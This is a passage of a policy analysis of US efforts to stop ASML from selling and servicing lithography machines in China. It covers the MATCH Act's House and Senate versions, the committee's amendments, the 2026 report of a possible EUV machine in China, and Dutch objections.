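In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department undersecretary, complained to Congress about allies "backfilling" and threatened unilateral action. He didn't specify which American curbs the allies had failed to match, though van Gerven thought servicing was a likely candidate. Like its predecessor, the Trump administration threatened more than it was willing to do. Hawkins and Leonard reported in their June 2026 story on ASML that it had first threatened to cut the company off from China, then moved to narrower proposals, and had obtained no substantive result.

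The demand has since moved to Congress, where the MATCH Act would bar ASML from servicing machines already sold to Chinese customers. On 25 November 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions. The next day the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reported that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" the following week. The Dutch were thus further from a servicing ban, at least in public, than in August 2024.

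### The case for and against a ban

American companies mainly want equal treatment. They had to withdraw from advanced Chinese factories while foreign competitors stayed, and McGuire argues that this moved market share to the competitors. The complaint is stronger against Tokyo Electron, a direct competitor, than against ASML, which has no American rival in scanners. Letting American engineers return would also make the treatment equal, so the complaint alone doesn't justify a ban. Christophe Fouquet, who became ASML's chief executive in 2024, said in September of that year that the curbs had become more "economically motivated" and that the national security case was "harder and harder" to make. Fouquet has an obvious commercial interest, but the letter from Lofgren and Padilla gives his claim some support because it emphasizes harm to American companies.

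The security argument for banning repairs depends on how much Chinese production would fall. The American Enterprise Institute expects China's existing DUV machines to be able to print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants for its AI chips in 2026. On that view, banning new sales but not repairs leaves the main source of Chinese AI chips in place. The institute would base a servicing ban on what a machine can do, not on who owns it. The American ban applies to factories that make advanced chips, and Hawkins and colleagues described officials' worry that SMIC could buy tools for a permitted plant and use them at a restricted one. A ban based on capabilities would avoid that problem but would also stop repairs at many factories making ordinary chips.

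Fouquet disputes that a ban would stop the machines. In November 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reported his remarks at an event held by the American outlet Semafor. He said that if ASML left, someone else would immediately begin servicing the machines under another brand. He added that this had already happened with other toolmakers' equipment and that the factories were still running. He did not name the toolmakers, but the obvious candidates are the American ones that withdrew in 2022.

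McGuire looks at the same factories and concludes the opposite, that they have kept running because Dutch and Japanese engineers stayed. Neither side can prove its case from the American withdrawal alone. Chinese factories have learned to operate without American engineers, but they have not had to do without ASML's, and a scanner may be much harder to maintain than an etching machine. An abrupt Dutch withdrawal would settle the question, but it would do considerable harm if McGuire turned out to be wrong.

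Fouquet said that maintaining the machines lets ASML know their condition accurately, and that it would lose "control" of them if it left. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), whose pseudonymous author claims 30 years in lithography, estimates that ASML has 350 immersion scanners in China, worth over $25 billion. According to the author, if ASML had to abandon them, a Chinese toolmaker could service them, take them apart and copy them piece by piece. It could also collect the data that the machines generate as they run, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which even the factories using the machines cannot see. The author considers this data more valuable than the hardware.

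A determined Chinese government could have had one of the machines already in the country dismantled at any time to copy it. It has presumably held back because factories need their scanners working and depend on ASML for that. A servicing ban would remove that reason for restraint, though it is unclear how far a copier would get. McGuire stresses how far behind China is, citing an estimate by ASML's chief executive that it would need 10 to 15 years to reach the company's most advanced technology. A Chinese company could learn to keep an old scanner running long before it could build a new one.

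ASML's management also expects tighter controls to speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said this about the MATCH Act in October 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). China was already trying to build its own scanners before the American controls, so the question is how much faster tighter controls would make it go. @lithos_graphein argues that Chinese factories have little reason to accept a worse domestic scanner as long as they can buy and run some of ASML's, and that a domestic maker cannot learn from factories it cannot get into. This reasoning would apply to restrictions on servicing as well as on sales.

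Chinese retaliation is the objection that governments have most reason to take seriously, because it could hurt companies with no part in the dispute, as Toyota feared. The American Enterprise Institute agrees that China would probably retaliate against the controls the institute proposes, and that they would cause deep friction with the Netherlands, but it thinks the risk to the American lead in AI is worse. ASML has somewhat less at stake than it did in 2024, when more than a third of its sales came from China. It expects about 20% in 2026.

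Much of the disagreement is about which years matter. A ban would do most harm to Chinese production soon after it began, before Chinese engineers had learned to do the work of ASML's engineers, and Chinese toolmakers would benefit later. The institute is worried about the chips Huawei can make now. @lithos_graphein would rather wait, since the chips China can make on its present scanners will become obsolete anyway. He or she thinks Washington is in a hurry because it believes artificial general intelligence is close.

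## The 2026 report of a possible EUV machine in China, and the MATCH Act

### What the officials alleged and what ASML replied

On 18 June 2026 Hawkins and Leonard reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's senior leaders in a series of meetings about a new fear in Washington that one of the company's EUV machines might be in China. Everyone had assumed that keeping those machines out was the one part of the policy that was working. According to the summary in Malay Mail, ASML disputed the substance of the concern, so the conversations very probably took place.

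Unnamed US officials said that EUV components and gear for transporting the machines had been shipped to China, and that SwaySure, a Chinese chip company, had received support. They gave no proof for these claims and would not say whether they had evidence of an actual machine. China could have received some parts without having a whole scanner. The transport gear would be stronger evidence of a machine, since it is hard to see why anyone would want it without one to move. Shipping records would be fairly easy to show to ASML or the Dutch government.

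ASML replied that 314 of its EUV machines were operating, another 26 were out of service, and none was in China. It also said that it could detect machines remotely and that customers could not move one on their own, which is plausible given their size and weight. In a public statement, it said that "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China" and denied having shipped components there.

The statement about shipping does not rule out a machine that reached China through someone else. The count does, if it is accurate, but outsiders cannot check it. The 26 retired machines are the most likely gap, since a scanner that nobody is running presumably sends no data and needs no visits from engineers. ASML also argued that EUV machines need constant upkeep from its own employees, which is a good reason to doubt that a Chinese factory is making chips on one. But a machine that did not run could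 still be worth taking apart and copying.

In their story, Hawkins and Leonard themselves raised the most awkward question for the officials, which was why Washington had not acted on what it suspected. By then the Trump administration had been pressing the Dutch for tighter controls for more than a year, without substantive result, and proof of a diverted EUV machine would have been its best argument. The evidence was more likely thin than too sensitive to use. Even if publishing it would have exposed a source, the Americans could have shown it to the Dutch in private, just as they gave Rutte an intelligence report in 2019 when they wanted to stop an EUV sale.

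Bloomberg Intelligence, the company's research arm, suggested that Chinese engineering might account for China's progress without a smuggled machine. The officials also had a reason to talk in June unrelated to new evidence. Two days before the story appeared, a congressman had drafted an amendment that would force Washington to act against allies whose controls were weaker than its own. Nothing in the story connects the amendment to the officials' decision to talk, and the timing may be a coincidence.

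No public finding appears to have confirmed the suspicion since. In November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) still stated without qualification that ASML had never shipped its EUV machines to China.

### What the MATCH Act would require

The amendment was a version of the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, had introduced the bill on 2 April with co-sponsors from both parties, so the June story did not prompt it. Even if the suspicion were true, it would be a better argument for enforcing existing rules than for passing this bill, which in lithography mainly targets immersion DUV.

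The first text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give the Commerce and State departments 60 days to list the machines and factories it covers. A machine qualifies if no "country of concern" (a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) makes a comparable one in high volume. The list must include every immersion DUV scanner, however old. It also covers factories in those countries that make advanced chips, and every factory owned by SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, or any Chinese toolmaker, regardless of what the factory makes. Factories that foreign companies already own in China are mostly exempt.

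American diplomats would immediately ask the allies that make such machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to refuse all licences for selling or servicing the listed machines anywhere in China. The allies would have to refuse much more at the listed factories, including even ordinary parts and servicing for older tools. After 150 days, which could be extended once by 90, the two departments would report to Congress which allies had adopted these controls. Washington would have to impose the controls itself for any ally that had not.

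It could do that because the bill covers foreign goods with any controlled American content, whereas the earlier 25% threshold excluded ASML's EUV machine. The bill also covers foreign products containing chips presumably made with American technology, and nearly every modern chipmaking tool must contain such chips. Alternatively, Washington could restrict what foreign toolmakers do with essential American components, such as the light sources ASML gets from California.

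The bill would add less legal power than it appears to, because the Commerce Department already has the foreign direct product rule. Tom's Hardware considers the transfer of authority from the executive branch to Congress the biggest change. Officials under both Biden and Trump threatened allies with unilateral controls and then held back. The bill would remove that choice, which would make the threat more believable but leave American negotiators with less to offer a government willing to meet only some of the US demands.

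The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which Senator Pete Ricketts introduced on 13 April, puts more weight on diplomacy. It describes an agreement, helped by "positive incentives", as the best path. Before Washington acted alone, the departments would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that further delay would materially undermine national security. The Senate text would count a Chinese machine as comparable only if advanced chipmakers outside the countries of concern preferred it to the market leader's or were indifferent between the two, and if production covered 75% of those countries' demand.

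### What the House committee took out

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). It worked from a replacement text by Baumgartner, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which was milder in several places:

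| Provision | As introduced | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Licences to sell listed machines in China | Denied | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, no stated policy of denial |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named | Not named |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Named | Covered by a category in the US control list |
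| Cryogenic etching machines | Named | Not named |

The change to servicing matters most for ASML. A licence requirement without a policy of denial would let American or Dutch officials keep approving repairs. But the substitute is not entirely clear on this. It also requires a yearly certification that officials review servicing applications "under the same standard", directly after a clause about the presumption of denial for exports. That could mean that repairs should face the same presumption, or only that Washington and its allies should review them in the same way.

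Leaving out Huawei and Hua Hong is a concession only for their plants that make older chips. A Huawei plant that makes advanced chips would still be on the list because of what it makes. SMIC, CXMT and YMTC remain covered through a reference to an earlier law, and so do Chinese toolmakers. The substitute also dropped a clause that would have covered any company with a joint venture or research agreement with one of the named firms.

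Tom's Hardware makes a similar point about cryogenic etching, a way of cutting deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Existing American rules already restrict such machines when they are going to advanced factories. Tom's Hardware also found that the limits on immersion scanners had survived in full. It reported that the 150-day deadline and the five named Chinese chip companies had survived too, but the substitute contradicts both claims. In November, Stanciuc still gave the deadline as 150 days, which is right for the Senate bill and the original House text but not for the version before the committee.

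The committee adopted one more amendment by Baumgartner on a voice vote. His later draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 16 June, kept the 240 days and the softer wording on servicing. It also added a provision that bears directly on reporting like Leonard's. Officials could give Congress their certification of allied compliance and their reports on allied controls in confidence, and the committees would have to keep them from the public. A new understanding with the Netherlands or Japan could then satisfy the law without anyone outside government seeing its terms, much as in January 2023.

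Congress would at least be able to check whether an ally was keeping to the controls. If an ally adopted them and later weakened them, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. Both the committee substitute and the June draft specify that this includes weakening them through "licensing administration policies or practices", such as keeping a strict rule on paper but approving most applications.

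### The case for the bill and the objections

Brian Mast, who chairs the committee, made the strongest claim for the bill. "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips", he said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), and he expected that to remain true for years. This is an overstatement, because a ban on new sales would not stop China from using the immersion scanners it already has. The provision most likely to affect those scanners would have denied them servicing, but the committee version weakened it.

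The Senate sponsors' argument about evasion is better. A statement from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) describes American controls as a patchwork of restrictions on particular companies, which Beijing bypasses with front companies. A rule covering all of China would remove the need to work out who really owns a buyer. Timing was another reason for the bill. On 20 April John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee and a co-sponsor, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that ASML planned to start shipping some of its DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026).

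The Ricketts statement also complains that the present arrangement "puts American companies last". American toolmakers have wanted equal treatment since the first controls, and the committee's text gives them much of what they want. Officials could not extend the deadline in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Another clause states that the act does not direct the government to adopt unilateral controls that allied controls do not match in practical effect. The wording is awkward, but it seems meant to assure American companies that they will not again face stricter rules alone. Dropping cryogenic etching from the list may also help American toolmakers and Tokyo Electron, since they sell etching machines and ASML does not.

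ASML stands to lose the most. *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch business newspaper, estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is probably an upper limit, because ASML could still sell to existing foreign-owned plants in China and sell older, dry machines to Chinese factories that are not on the list. The company expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from nearly a third in 2025. Its finance chief's warning about faster Chinese substitutes applies whatever the size of the loss.

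The Dutch government mainly objects to the US deciding other countries' export rules. In November its foreign ministry told Politico that each country sets its own export rules and that measures reaching beyond a country's borders were "unacceptable between partners", as Stanciuc reported. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) called this a formal rejection of the bill. The Hague could still tighten its own rules later without contradicting this objection, and the bill would let Washington lift its controls once an ally had adopted equivalent ones. But after such public statements, any Dutch government that tightened its rules would look as if it had given in.

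Japan would face the same deadline but have less to change on lithography. Its 2023 rules already require licences for all immersion machines, so Tokyo would mainly have to start refusing applications from China. Licensing repairs would be a bigger step, and Chinese officials reportedly threatened severe retaliation over it in 2024. Beijing's objection to the bill is much like the Dutch one. People's Daily Online, the Chinese state outlet, called the bill "long-arm jurisdiction" and quoted Dutch critics.

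### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill was not yet law at the beginning of December. Baumgartner had written his June draft as an amendment to a larger House measure, apparently the National Defense Authorization Act. Legislators often attach bills to this defence act because Congress passes one every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another.

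Support for the MATCH Act grew in November. Stanciuc attributes this to reports, unrelated to lithography, linking Jensen Huang, by then the former chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

In early December, as a crucial vote in Congress approached, the Dutch parliament wrote to members of Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was meant to protect. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) described the letter as an unusually coordinated intervention. Jetten, the prime minister, was seeking European support and criticised the bill in Paris with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, beside him.

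If the June version became law at the end of 2026, the allies would have until late August 2027 to comply, or late October with the extension. Chinese factories could use those months to buy machines, as they did in 2023. To grant the extension, officials would have to certify that it served American security despite the risk of further stockpiling, and tell Congress what they had done to prevent stockpiling. The bill has no similar safeguard for the first 240 days.
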